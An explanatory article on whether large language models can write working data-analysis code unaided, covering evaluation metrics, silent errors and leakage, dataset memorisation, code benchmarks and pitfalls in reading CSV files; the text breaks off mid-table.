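# Can large language models write working data-analysis code unaided?

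## What it means for data-analysis code to work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Much of the training text is program code, so LLMs can also write programs. People with no training in data science now use chatbots built on LLMs, such as ChatGPT, to analyse data. They describe what they want in plain language and get back code, usually in Python. The code usually relies on free libraries such as pandas, which handles tables, and scikit-learn, which provides standard machine-learning methods.

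The LLM writes the code, and running that code produces a separate, far smaller predictive model, which estimates an outcome for new cases from the pattern in old ones.

Whether data-analysis code written by an LLM "works" depends on what someone checks, how they used the LLM, and how much help they gave it.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose the manager of a phone company has a spreadsheet of customers and types: "predict which customers will leave, from this file". A minimal program for that request might look like this:

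```python
import pandas as pd
from sklearn.ensemble import RandomForestClassifier
from sklearn.model_selection import train_test_split

customers = pd.read_csv("customers.csv")                    # load
print(customers.head())                                     # inspect
details = pd.get_dummies(customers.drop(columns="left"))    # prepare
train_x, test_x, train_y, test_y = train_test_split(
    details, customers["left"])                             # split
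model = RandomForestClassifier().fit(train_x, train_y)      # train
print(model.score(test_x, test_y))                          # evaluate
```

Loading reads the file into memory as a table. Inspecting means checking which columns the table has, what kinds of values they hold and how many values are missing. Preparing, or preprocessing, covers all changes to the raw data before training, such as filling in missing values, rescaling numbers or, as in this example, turning categories like "monthly contract" into columns that a predictive model can use.

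Splitting divides the customers at random into two groups, the training data and the test data. The program fits the predictive model to the training data, using both the customers' details and the outcome. It sets aside the test data, by default a quarter of the rows, until the end, when it compares the model's predictions with what happened. Without that separation the score would mean little, because a flexible model can reproduce the rows it was trained on almost perfectly and still predict badly for other customers. Training takes one line here and uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Evaluation prints the score as a single number.

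Real analyses are seldom linear. *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?* (2025) describes the typical workflow as interactive, with analysts reading intermediate results and going back to refine earlier steps. The boundaries between stages are also partly a matter of preference. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, also counts six stages, but its first covers extraction, cleaning, integration and quality checks.

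Even this tiny program relies on guesses that the file has a column named "left", that this column records what the manager means by leaving, and that every other column, including customer numbers, is a fair basis for prediction. The request does not specify any of this. A wrong column name stops the program at once, but misreading the file may produce no error message.

### Reading the number at the end

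Suppose the test data hold 1,000 customers, of whom 100 really left, and the predictions come out like this:

| | Customer left | Customer stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: leaves | 60 | 90 |
| Prediction: stays | 40 | 810 |

The basic measures for yes-or-no predictions all come from these four counts. With the definitions in scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, they are:

- Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right: (60 + 810) / 1,000 = 0.87.
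- Sensitivity, also called recall, the share of real leavers that the predictive model finds: 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.60.
- Precision, the share of customers labelled as leavers who really left: 60 / (60 + 90) = 0.40.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity: 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48.

A program that predicted "stays" for everybody would have a higher accuracy here, 0.90, but would find no leavers. Accuracy therefore misleads when one outcome is rare. It is still the usual default score for classifiers in scikit-learn, and the last line of the manager's program prints it.

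All four counts in the table also depend on a decision threshold, so they can change even when the predictive model stays the same. Most predictive models give each customer a probability of leaving, and the code turns that into a yes or no by comparing it with the threshold, usually 0.5. A lower threshold flags more customers, so sensitivity rises or stays the same and precision usually drops.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page for developers, explains it as the probability that the predictive model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two leavers have predicted probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and three stayers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the leaver ranks higher in five of the six leaver-stayer pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.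 Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A predictive model can rank customers well and still miss most leavers if the threshold is set too high.

None of these measures suits a request to predict a quantity, such as how much each customer will spend next year. The usual measure for that is root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between each true value $y_i$ and its prediction $\hat{y}_i$ over all $n$ cases.

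$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Errors of 10, 10 and 40 euros give a root mean squared error of about 24.5 euros, more than their plain average of 20, because squaring makes large errors count for more. A lower value is better, but scikit-learn's model-comparison tools reverse the sign so that a higher score is always better. Beginners may be puzzled by the resulting negative error.

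### Running, answering the question, holding up on new data

A program can print a result and still be worthless. People mean at least three things when they say that generated code worked: that it ran to the end without an error, that it did what the user asked, or that its result would hold on new data.

Whether code runs is the easiest thing to check and the least informative. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, a paper on software for catching mistakes in automated analysis, point out that code can run successfully without answering the intended question. They use the term "silent errors" for computations that finish normally but produce plausible, incorrect output. In one of their examples, the task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The code didn't specify how to match the rows, so it paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and returned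 a tidy table of 25 rows.

The manager could have the same problem. The file might mark some accounts as "paused", and the code might count those customers as having left. The program runs, and its accuracy figure may even be correct and still hold next month, but it describes customers who pause or leave, and the manager asked only about those who leave. So the three meanings of "work" are not levels that each include the ones below.

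Code with two steps in the wrong order can run without error and report a result that would not hold on new data. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* gives an example that uses a table of 200 rows and 10,000 columns of random numbers, with each row randomly assigned to one of two classes. The columns carry no information about the labels, so no method can be expected to exceed an accuracy of 0.5 on new rows. The faulty program picks the 25 columns that best match the labels across all 200 rows, and only afterward splits the rows into a training set and a test set. It runs without error and reports a test accuracy of 0.76.

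The accuracy of 0.76 comes from picking columns before splitting the data. Among 10,000 random columns, some will correlate with the labels by chance. The program picked those columns using the test rows as well as the training rows, so they also seem useful in the test. When the program splits first and picks columns from the training rows alone, accuracy falls to 0.5. This is data leakage, meaning that information from the test data reaches the training process. It is a nasty fault because a user who had asked for "the best 25 columns, a classifier and its accuracy" would have received all three.

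Studies often measure one of these things, and readers mistake it for another. According to *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of errors in generated code, many benchmarks score a program only by whether it passes unit tests, which are small automatic checks of its behaviour. Unit tests can catch a misunderstood request if their author anticipated the misunderstanding. The 0.76 would pass a test that only checked for a number between 0 and 1.

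In *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges*, Ma and Ji (2025) recorded whether the code produced a prediction file that Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, would accept. They separately recorded how well the predictions scored there against outcomes that the code never had. Such a score is much closer to evidence about new data, but only new data that resembles the old. For example, if a phone company doubles its prices in January, last year's customers are a poor guide to who will leave.

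### Ways of using a language model

The manager might get the program in several ways, and the differences matter as much as the choice of LLM.

In single-shot generation, the LLM writes the code once, from the prompt, without running it or seeing the data. The manager copies the code to a computer and tries it. The "inspect" line in the program above then prints five rows for a person to look at, but the LLM has already written the lines below it and can't use those rows to revise them. Some experiments give the LLM slightly more information. For one comparison, Ma and Ji pasted in the task description and the first ten lines of each file and asked for all the code in a single chunk, so the LLM had the column names but still couldn't test its code.

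A chatbot that can run code works directly on the uploaded file. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* explains that for some tasks ChatGPT writes and runs Python in a stateful notebook, so tables and results stay in memory between steps. The chatbot can therefore list the columns before writing code that depends on them. The manager reads the reply and decides what to ask next.

An agent opens files, runs code, reads the output and revises, often through many steps without human intervention. Designs vary. Among the systems that *DSArena* (2026) lists, Data Interpreter represents a task as a graph of dependent steps and checks the code as it goes, while AutoKaggle divides cleaning, feature engineering (building useful columns out of raw ones) and modelling among several specialised agents. A chatbot that hits an error and tries again within one reply is also acting as a small agent, so the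 two differ mostly in how many rounds of running and revising happen before a person looks at the result.

Results from one of these arrangements do not carry over to another. If single-shot code contains a wrong column name, it crashes on the manager's computer and counts as a failure. A chatbot with the file gets the error message and can repair the line, so the same mistake may never appear in its results. Likewise, an agent's success after twenty rounds doesn't mean that code copied from a chat window will run the first time. Extra rounds also don't help equally with every fault, since some, like the leak in the program with the 0.76, produce no error message to react to.

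Researchers call the software around an LLM the harness or scaffold. It assembles the prompt, runs the LLM's code, handles errors, shortens the history when it grows too long and stops the run after a set number of steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a benchmark score depends on both the LLM and these design choices, although published scores usually list only the LLM. Changing the scaffold alone can reorder a ranking, so *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same LLMs in several scaffolds when the goal is to evaluate the LLMs themselves. Someone evaluating a finished product can treat the scaffold as part of that product.

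### What counts as "unaided"

"Unaided" can mean that nobody edited the code, gave advice about method, or wrote a detailed prompt. Published studies use different definitions, and an experiment can forbid one of these kinds of help while allowing another.

In *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models*, Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to write code for predicting deaths in the year after a hip fracture, and they ran the code without editing it. But they chose the modelling tool themselves and put much of the expertise into a structured prompt, which they designed to replicate the method of their own hand-built models.

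In *Large language models streamline automated machine learning for clinical studies* (2024), Tayebi Arasteh, Han and colleagues gave a GPT-4 version of ChatGPT a brief description of each clinical study and its data, and asked for the best predictive model. They deliberately offered no machine-learning guidance, even when ChatGPT prompted them for it.

Ma and Ji let graduate students on a data-science course help o1 and o3, but not by giving them code or even a plain-language paraphrase of code. The students could suggest a method or a software package, paste in error messages, ask for something better, and choose which version of the code to hand in. These rules fairly reflect how people use chatbots, and they allow quite a lot of steering.

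The manager's one-line request would be unaided in all of these senses, and none of the three experiments tests exactly that. People can also help before anyone types a prompt. The hip-fracture data came from hospital records that were already in order, and specialists had confirmed what the variables meant. Tayebi Arasteh's team supplied training and test data as separate sets and withheld the test outcomes, as Kaggle does in its competitions. In both cases, people made the split used to compute the final score. The manager has one spreadsheet, so the generated code has to make that split itself.

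## Why code for famous built-in datasets usually works

Machine-learning tutorials usually start with a built-in dataset, a small, clean, well-known one that ships with a software library. The best known is Iris, which holds four measurements, in centimetres, of 150 flowers from three species. "Train a classifier on Iris and report its accuracy" is among the easiest requests in the field, and LLMs usually get it right because the data comes mostly prepared and the dataset appears many times in their training text.

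### What the loader has already decided

In scikit-learn, one call loads Iris:

```python
from sklearn.datasets import load_iris
x, y = load_iris(return_X_y=True)
```

Now `x` holds the measurements and `y` the species, and the program can go straight on to splitting and training. If the same flowers are in a raw CSV file (a plain text table with values separated by commas), the code might be:

```python
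import pandas as pd
flowers = pd.read_csv("flowers.csv")
x = flowers[["sepal_length", "sepal_width",
             "petal_length", "petal_width"]]
y = flowers["species"]
```

This code is only a little longer, but nearly every line contains a guess. For example, the Iris file in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, has no header row. By default, pandas would use the first flower's data as column names, leaving a table of 149 rows. The code above would then stop because no column is named "sepal_length". Code that selected columns by position would still run, but its results would leave out the first flower.

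The loader spares the LLM all of these decisions:

| Decision | With `load_iris` | With a raw CSV file |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Installed with the library | The code needs the right path and file name |
| Layout | 150 rows, one per flower | Separator, header row, text encoding and stray notes can all vary |
| Types | Four columns of decimal numbers | Numbers may arrive as text, such as "5,1" |
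| Missing values | None | Blanks, "n/a" or a code such as -999 |
| Target column | Already separate, in `y` | Somebody has to say which column to predict |
| Labels | 0, 1 and 2, one per species | One species may appear under several spellings |
| Inputs | Only the four measurements | Row numbers and other useless columns may sit among them |
| Class sizes | 50 flowers of each species | Unknown until somebody counts |

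Scikit-learn's maintainers have corrected two wrong data points in the library's copy of Iris. The UCI copy still contains them, so the two versions have differed since scikit-learn 0.20. The library also supplies the input columns of its diabetes dataset already centred and rescaled, so leaving the rescaling step out of a script does no harm.

Code for Iris can still go wrong because the rows are sorted by species. A program that kept the last quarter of them for testing would test on only one species. A random split, like the one in the manager's program, avoids this problem whether or not the LLM used it for that reason.

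### The LLM has met the data before

Textbooks, tutorials and code repositories have reprinted the classic datasets for decades. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) therefore concludes that LLMs' training data almost certainly included these datasets and their labels.

Two papers with the same main title measured how much of that material LLMs had retained. Their results are dated, since they mostly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time, but researchers still use their methods. The earlier paper, *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024), distinguishes three things. An LLM has *knowledge* of a dataset if it can give facts such as the column names and permitted values. It has *learned* from the dataset if it can reproduce the statistical pattern, such as how income tends to vary with education. It has *memorised* the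 dataset if it can reproduce particular rows that nobody could work out from the pattern.

They proposed four tests for memorisation, which a larger team, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, then applied to more datasets:

- In the header test, the LLM gets the first few rows of the file and has to continue with the next ones, word for word.
- In the row-completion test, it gets several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to produce the next row.
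- In the feature-completion test, it gets one row with a single, nearly unique value missing, such as a name or a number with many decimals, and has to fill in that value.
- In the first-token test, it again gets consecutive rows from a random place, but has to produce only the first token of the next row. A token is the small chunk of text, often a few characters, in which LLMs read and write.

The tests work because real measurements vary partly by chance, so nobody can consistently guess the exact petal width of the next flower in a file without having seen the file. A clear pass is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, but a fail is much weaker evidence against it, since the LLM may have memorised rows that the prompt didn't get it to reproduce.

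For GPT-4, the two papers together give this picture:

| Datasets | First rows memorised? | Random rows memorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, Wine, Titanic, OpenML Diabetes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult, California Housing, scikit-learn's own diabetes dataset | Yes | No evidence |
| Spaceship Titanic, ACS Income, ACS Travel, ICU, FICO, Pneumonia | No evidence | No evidence |

GPT-3.5 gave similar results, though more of its results for random rows were ambiguous. The datasets in the last row of the table were controls. Some first appeared in 2022, after the original GPT-4's training data ended. Pneumonia, a set of health-care records, has never been public, and FICO, a credit dataset, is available only to people who register. GPT-4 never produced FICO's rows. In an ordinary chat it replied that it did not know the column names, but it produced them with better prompting, so asking a chatbot whether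 it knows a dataset is a poor way to find out.

An LLM probably memorises the top of a file and not the middle because the top appears online more often. Bordt and colleagues note that the first rows often appear in Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code with its output. Printing the first five rows is a standard step, as in the manager's program, and every published notebook that does it adds another copy of those rows to the web.

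LLMs differ widely in how much they have memorised. All five open models in the larger study completed random rows of Iris, but for most other datasets they could reproduce at most the opening rows. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reran the four tests on other open models. Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 Iris rows correctly, while Llama-8B completed 5. None of the models could reproduce much of Adult or Titanic, although another of the paper's tests indicated that they had seen those datasets. The paper concludes that word-for-word recall is too coarse a measure.

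A newer test for memorization doesn't require exact recall. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* describes showing an LLM rows from every class but one, then asking it to label the rows from the missing class. An LLM learning only from the prompt should score about zero, because the right answer never appears there. Instead, the tested LLM recovered the original labels of Iris and a breast cancer dataset almost perfectly.

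### Predictions from familiar and altered data

The larger *Elephants* study also tested whether memorisation distorts results. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twenty labelled rows as text, in the form "IF Age = 30, WorkClass = Private, ... THEN Income =", and asked for the label of another row. They then repeated the task with the same data in three disguises. The first changed a few digits that hardly matter and obscured names and ID numbers. The second renamed the columns without changing their meaning and rounded the values. The third reduced everything to standardised numbers in columns called X1, X2 and so on. These are some of the accuracies for GPT-4:

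| Dataset | Original | Digits and names altered | Columns renamed | Anonymous numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (memorised) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Iris (memorised) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| ACS Income (control) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| FICO (control) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The Titanic dataset lists the ship's passengers, and the task is to predict who survived. Logistic regression, a simple standard method, scored 0.79. GPT-4 scored 0.96, but did worse when the passengers' names were obscured. On the memorised datasets, altering the format lowered scores by about 6 percentage points on average. On the control datasets, the first two alterations made little difference. Using anonymous numbers lowered scores on nearly all the datasets, which suggests that the LLMs had been relying on what words like "age" and "income" mean. This is a legitimate way to make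 predictions, and it also works on new data.

Bordt and colleagues admit that without these checks they might have concluded that GPT-4 often beats traditional methods. Few researchers seem to run such checks. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found no analysis of contamination in the evaluations it reviewed, several of which relied on famous datasets such as Adult and Titanic.

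### From remembered rows to written code

In these experiments, the LLM read rows in its prompt and named the label itself. Nobody wrote or ran a program to make the predictions, so the experiments do not show that generated code for Iris scores well because the LLM has memorised Iris.

With generated code, the predictions come from a separate model that the program trains, and that model was not trained on textbooks. Labels the LLM has memorized can't affect the score unless it copies them into the code, so a test accuracy of 0.97 from a generated Iris script is not inflated in the way GPT-4's 0.96 on Titanic was.

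Knowledge of the dataset's layout does carry over. An LLM that can recite the column names and permitted values can write code that uses them correctly without opening the file. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o could reproduce the column names of a public heart-disease dataset, down to spellings such as "ST_Slope" and "RestingECG". Knowing these names would prevent the most obvious crash in a single-shot program. An LLM that has memorised rows of Iris has probably also seen many scripts for Iris, but the tests on rows can't show how closely it follows those scripts.

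A small experiment in *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence about code. It used 20 exercises from numpy-100, a set for the numerical library NumPy whose solutions people have copied several thousand times on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's Codex-002, an early code-writing LLM, was right 72.5% of the time. When the researchers reworded the exercises without changing the solution, its accuracy fell to 50.8%. When they changed what the exercises asked for but kept them equally hard, for example by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum, its accuracy was 23.6%. In 36% of cases after such a change, Codex-002 still gave the answer to the original exercise.

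The experiment shows a code-writing LLM answering a familiar question instead of the one in the prompt. It covered only twenty exercises and one model from 2022, so there is little reason to expect drops of that size from current LLMs.

*DataSciBench* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2025) mentions as a caveat that when a task used a well-known penguin dataset with certain columns left out, GPT-4o still wrote code to process the missing columns. The paper gives no rate for such errors, and changing the prompts fixed most of them. The model's knowledge of the standard dataset, which helps it write working code for that dataset, made its code fail on the altered copy. A missing column at least stops the program. If someone had instead kept the column names but changed their meaning, for example by recording body mass in ounces instead of grams, code written from memory could run to the end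 and give wrong results.

### How benchmarks score code that uses libraries

Loading Iris takes one line, and the rest of the request consists of calls to a library. For several years, researchers have isolated and tested the ability to write such calls, using benchmarks of many small programming tasks. The LLM writes code from a description, and the benchmark runs it on inputs the LLM has not seen. The outputs must match those of a reference solution on every test, usually with some allowance for rounding.

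The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that the LLM solves with a single attempt. Its relative pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. Researchers often generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones, and estimate the score for each task as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong. With 4 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 0.4, while pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or about 0.83. Pass@3 overstates the success rate for anyone without tests. The benchmark's tests show which of the three programs is right, but the manager with the customer spreadsheet would have to guess. Pass@1 is a much better estimate for someone who copies the first answer from a chat window.

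Later benchmarks followed the design of DS-1000, for which Lai's team ran the numpy-100 experiment. The benchmark has 1,000 problems covering seven Python libraries, including pandas and scikit-learn. The team drew them from 451 questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and reworked more than half so that an LLM couldn't pass by reproducing the published answer. Some problems also restrict how the code may work, for instance by forbidding a slow loop. When the team checked by hand, only 1.8% of the programs that passed were wrong. The best model in 2022, Codex-002, solved 43.3% of the problems.

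The problems are short, though, with an average of 3.6 lines per reference solution and 1.6 tests per problem. *DSCodeBench*, by Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, presents a harder set of 1,000 tasks built from real code on GitHub. Its solutions average 22.5 lines, and each task has 200 test inputs generated by a script. GPT-4o scored a pass@1 of 0.392 on these tasks, compared with 0.451 when the same team ran it on DS-1000. It did best with PyTorch, a library for neural networks (0.591), and fairly well with scikit-learn (0.485), but scored only 0.366 with pandas, which handles most table preparation.

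Because DSCodeBench runs so many tests per task, it also shows how often code is partly right. In an average run, GPT-4o's code passed every test on about 392 tasks, failed every test on about 503, and passed only some tests on the remaining 105. A user who tried one of those partly correct programs on a single example could easily have thought it worked.

Both benchmarks relieve the LLM of much of the same work as the Iris loader does. In DS-1000, the surrounding code has already created the table. For DSCodeBench, the researchers systematically removed file operations, and their task descriptions average 474 words and include the function's inputs, outputs and logical steps. A longer version of the paper, *DSCodeBench* (2025), criticises the prompts in DS-1000 as badly formatted, vague and full of conversational content. That is a fair complaint about measurement, but most people also write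 to chatbots in a vague, conversational way, so a high score on tidy specifications is weak evidence of how well an LLM would handle the manager's one-line request.

*MLAlgo-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on tasks closer to writing whole programs. In 121 tasks, the LLM had to write machine-learning algorithms from detailed descriptions. In another 97, it had to write the complete program for a Kaggle competition, given a description of the data and a summary of a top competitor's solution to follow. A program passed only if it ran and its results were comparable to a reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both sets, passing 48.8% of the algorithm tasks and 21.6% of the Kaggle tasks.

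The error analysis helps explain why code for Iris usually works. In the Kaggle tasks, the LLMs made few mistakes when calling ready-made methods from scikit-learn and similar libraries, but they often made mistakes when processing the dataset. A built-in dataset needs little processing, so the LLM mostly has to call those methods. The first part of the benchmark is harder than anything most users need, since libraries already supply the standard algorithms.

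### Scores in 2026

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so their scores don't represent the current state of the art. Recent models seem to have no published scores on DS-1000 or DSCodeBench, so the best available comparison is a similar benchmark, *DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,000 tasks collected from Stack Overflow questions about making data-science code faster. GPT-5.4 solved 66.9% of them on the first attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61.3%. The code had to finish within five seconds on each test, including tests with large inputs, so some failures may have been correct but slow programs.

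Scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but one older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was tested on three of them. It scored 0.419 on DS-1000 and 0.229 on DSCodeBench, and solved 34.1% of Gong's tasks. GPT-5.4 solved nearly twice as many of Gong's tasks under the same rules. It did better on NumPy (76.8%) than on pandas (65.3%), and solved only 37.6% of the tasks that used less common libraries. That lower score is what one would expect if models do better with libraries that appear more often in their training text, although those tasks may also be harder.

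*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of the newest models in a neighbouring field, finite element analysis, which engineers use to simulate physical objects such as loaded beams. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each wrote 82.4% of the functions correctly in a single pass, Claude Opus 5 wrote 78.8%, and GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 54.1%, so the choice of model still matters a great deal.

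GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 was 93.5%, but it got all three attempts right on only 68.8% of the tasks. If every task had the same 82.4% chance of success and attempts were independent, those figures would be about 99% and 56%. So the model solves some tasks almost every time and almost never solves others, and asking again after a failure helps less than the average suggests.

None of these benchmarks tests the plain Iris request, but it is safe to infer that the code usually works. The data need no preparation, the library calls are among the most common, and even 2024 models made few mistakes with such calls. It would be surprising if code from the current leading models failed.

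### What a good result on Iris is worth

If a generated program trains a classifier on Iris and reports a sensible accuracy, the libraries are installed, and the LLM can use their current commands and put loading, splitting, training and evaluation in a workable order. The program also gives a beginner a working example to learn from.

Accuracy on Iris is almost useless for comparing programs. With scikit-learn's default split, the test set has only 38 flowers, so a single mistake changes the accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Most reasonable methods also do well on Iris. The three species are equally common and no values are missing, so the dataset doesn't test whether a program mishandles rare outcomes or missing values.

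A somewhat better test is to alter familiar material, as Lai's and Bordt's teams did. A user can save Iris as a CSV file, rename the columns, delete one of them, blank out a few values, and ask for the program again without mentioning Iris. If the code still refers to "petal_width", the LLM has written it for the famous dataset rather than the file. Even code that passes hasn't been tested against most of what can go wrong with a user-supplied file, because the user who made the alterations knows exactly where they are.

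## Reading a file the model has never seen

Unlike the Iris dataset, a file from a company's billing system has no loader that already settles how to read it, and no LLM can have memorised its column names. In single-shot generation, the LLM has to guess the file's layout unless the user describes it. The manager's program calls `pd.read_csv("customers.csv")` with no other settings, so pandas applies its defaults, which may not match the file. According to the pandas guide *IO tools (text, CSV, HDF5, ...)*, it splits each line at the commas and takes the column names from the first row.

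The same wrong guess can often cause either a crash or a silent error, depending on what the next few lines of code do with the table.

### What the code has to get right

| Unknown | A wrong guess crashes the code if | A wrong guess causes a silent error if | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | No file exists at that path | An old copy of the file is there | Print the full path and the date of the last change |
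| Encoding | The bytes are invalid in the chosen encoding | The bytes are valid but stand for other letters | Look at names with accents or non-Latin letters |
| Delimiter | Everything lands in one column and the code asks for another by name | Unquoted commas inside values, such as "5,1" for 5.1, add a field to every row | Count the columns |
| Header row | The code asks for a column by name | The code selects columns by position, and the first record disappears | Compare the top of the table with the file |
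| Column names | No column has that name | Two columns have similar names and the code uses the wrong one | Print the names and ask what each means |
| Types | Text reaches a step that needs numbers | Codes lose their leading zeros, or days and months change places | Print each column's type and the earliest and latest dates |
| Missing-value codes | A "?" turns a column of numbers into text, and training stops | A -999 counts as a real number | Print each column's extremes and most common values |
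| Join key | One of the tables lacks the column | Both tables have the column, but it identifies different things | Count the rows before and after, and the rows without a match |

An encoding is the rule that turns a file's bytes into letters. By default, pandas reads files as UTF-8, the most common encoding today, and stops with an error at bytes that UTF-8 doesn't allow. Switching to Latin-1, an older encoding for western European languages, gets rid of the error because every possible byte stands for some character in Latin-1, but the resulting text may not make sense.

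While building the tests for DataSciBench, Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs had trouble choosing an encoding for CSV files with Chinese content. Even with a hint that the file was in Chinese, the models might pick "latin" instead of "gbk", a common encoding for Chinese. Reading the file as "latin" turns 北京 (Beijing) into "±±¾©". A program that uses the city only as a category may predict just as well with the garbled names, because they still differ from one another, but a program that selects the customers in 北京 will find none.

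Type conversions can cause mistakes that are harder to notice. pandas infers each column's type from its values, so a column whose values all look like numbers becomes numeric. *What's new in 3.1.0* (2026), the pandas release notes, warns that zero-padded account numbers and zip codes lose their leading zeros this way. Dates stay as text until the code converts them, and the conversion reads the month first by default. If a European company dates twelve monthly invoices 01/01/2026, 01/02/2026 and so on up to 01/12/2026, the conversion turns them into twelve consecutive days in January. pandas raises no error because these are all valid dates.

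The software cannot parse some other date formats at all. In *Improving Data Preparation for CSV Files with LLMs*, van Renen, Rengert and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 50 date and time formats. Of these, pandas parsed 8 and PostgreSQL, a widely used database, parsed 26. The team then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write parsing rules, which handled all 50. Codex had seen the formats beforehand, so this result mainly shows that writing such rules is easy once the format is known.

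Pandas treats blank fields and a list of common markers, including "NA", "N/A", "null" and "None", as missing values, but it reads -999 as an ordinary number. If a tenth of the customers have -999 where their age should be, and the rest are 45 on average, the average age comes out at about -59. Anyone who printed that average would notice the problem, but the manager's program never prints it and trains the random forest on the column anyway.

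A single "?" in the column of monthly charges makes pandas read the whole column as text. The manager's program then passes it to `get_dummies`, which replaces a text column with one yes-or-no column for each distinct value. So 49.90 and 49.95 become two unrelated categories, and the program trains on hundreds of these columns without an error. The default list of missing-value markers can also remove real data. It includes "None", even where that means the customer bought no extras, and "NA", the country code for Namibia.

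Several of these faults can occur in one official file. Van Renen's team shows an excerpt from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, in which a colon marks a missing value, some numbers have letters after them ("1.25080 ep"), and a single quoted column contains four columns of data. Someone who has worked with Eurostat data would expect all this, and an LLM might too if the user mentioned where the file came from.

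The installed version of the library is another unknown. pandas' *What’s new in 3.0.0* (2026) lists several settings that `read_csv` no longer accepts, including `delim_whitespace` and `date_parser`. Older tutorials use them, so an LLM that follows those tutorials can write a loading line that worked in 2023 but crashes now. The failure is annoying but fairly harmless, because the error message names the setting.

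### A stray comma at the end of each row

Suppose a clinic exports a small table of patients, and the export program adds a comma to the end of every data row:

```text
Glucose,Age,Outcome
148,50,1,
85,31,0,
183,32,1,
```

A person sees three columns and ignores the commas. To pandas, each row has four fields, the last one empty, while the header has only three names. When the rows have one field more than the header, pandas uses the first field as a label for the row and assigns the names to the remaining fields. The loading line runs without an error and produces this table, in which NaN marks a missing value:

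| Row label | Glucose | Age | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 50 | 1 | NaN |
| 85 | 31 | 0 | NaN |
| 183 | 32 | 1 | NaN |

Every value has moved one column to the left. If the user asks for the average glucose level, the program prints 37.7, which is the patients' average age, instead of 138.7.

The pandas guide includes almost the same example, and its remedy is to add `index_col=False` to the loading line. The current reference page for `read_csv` still recommends that setting for files with delimiters at the end of each line. Adding it to every program would be a mistake because some software writes a label at the start of each row without naming that column in the header, and the default handles those files correctly. With `index_col=False`, pandas would treat the labels as the first column, shift the data one column to the right and discard the last column.

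Two extra lines catch the fault:

```python
patients = pd.read_csv("patients.csv")
assert patients.index.equals(pd.RangeIndex(len(patients)))
assert not patients.isna().all().any()
```

The first check stops the program unless the row labels are 0, 1, 2 and so on, as they are when pandas numbers the rows itself. The second stops it if any column is completely empty. Either would catch the problem in the clinic's file. If a file's first column contains row numbers starting from 0, the shifted table passes the first check, but the second can still catch it. Printing the top of the table also works if somebody compares it with the file.

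Without a check, the result depends on the request. If the program tries to predict the outcome, scikit-learn raises an error because the target values are missing, and the code crashes some way below the line that caused the problem. The error message mentions missing values but not commas. Someone who pastes it into a chat might get back a line that fills the gaps with zeros. Every patient then has outcome 0, the random forest learns to predict 0, and the program reports an accuracy of 1.0.

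A single stray comma can cause the same fault if it is in the first row after the header. pandas takes the number of fields from that row and pads shorter rows with missing values, so the whole table shifts. If the first stray comma comes further down, that row has too many fields and pandas stops with an error. Here too, a hasty repair can make things worse, because setting `on_bad_lines="skip"` removes the error by dropping every such row without a warning.

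### Deciding whether the first row is a header

People can usually tell at a glance whether a file starts with column names. pandas doesn't check for them, but some other software does, and van Renen's team measured how often that software gets it wrong.

They collected 7,943 CSV files from Data.gov, the US government's open-data site, and 42,472 tables from Wikipedia. They made two copies of each, one with its header and one without its first three rows, so half of the roughly 100,000 test files had no header. They compared their own method with Python's built-in `Sniffer` and with DuckDB, a database that can read CSV files directly. These are the shares of files that each method got wrong:

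| Method | Data.gov, with header | Data.gov, no header | Wikipedia, with header | Wikipedia, no header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's Sniffer | 5.40% | 5.28% | 9.95% | 2.21% |
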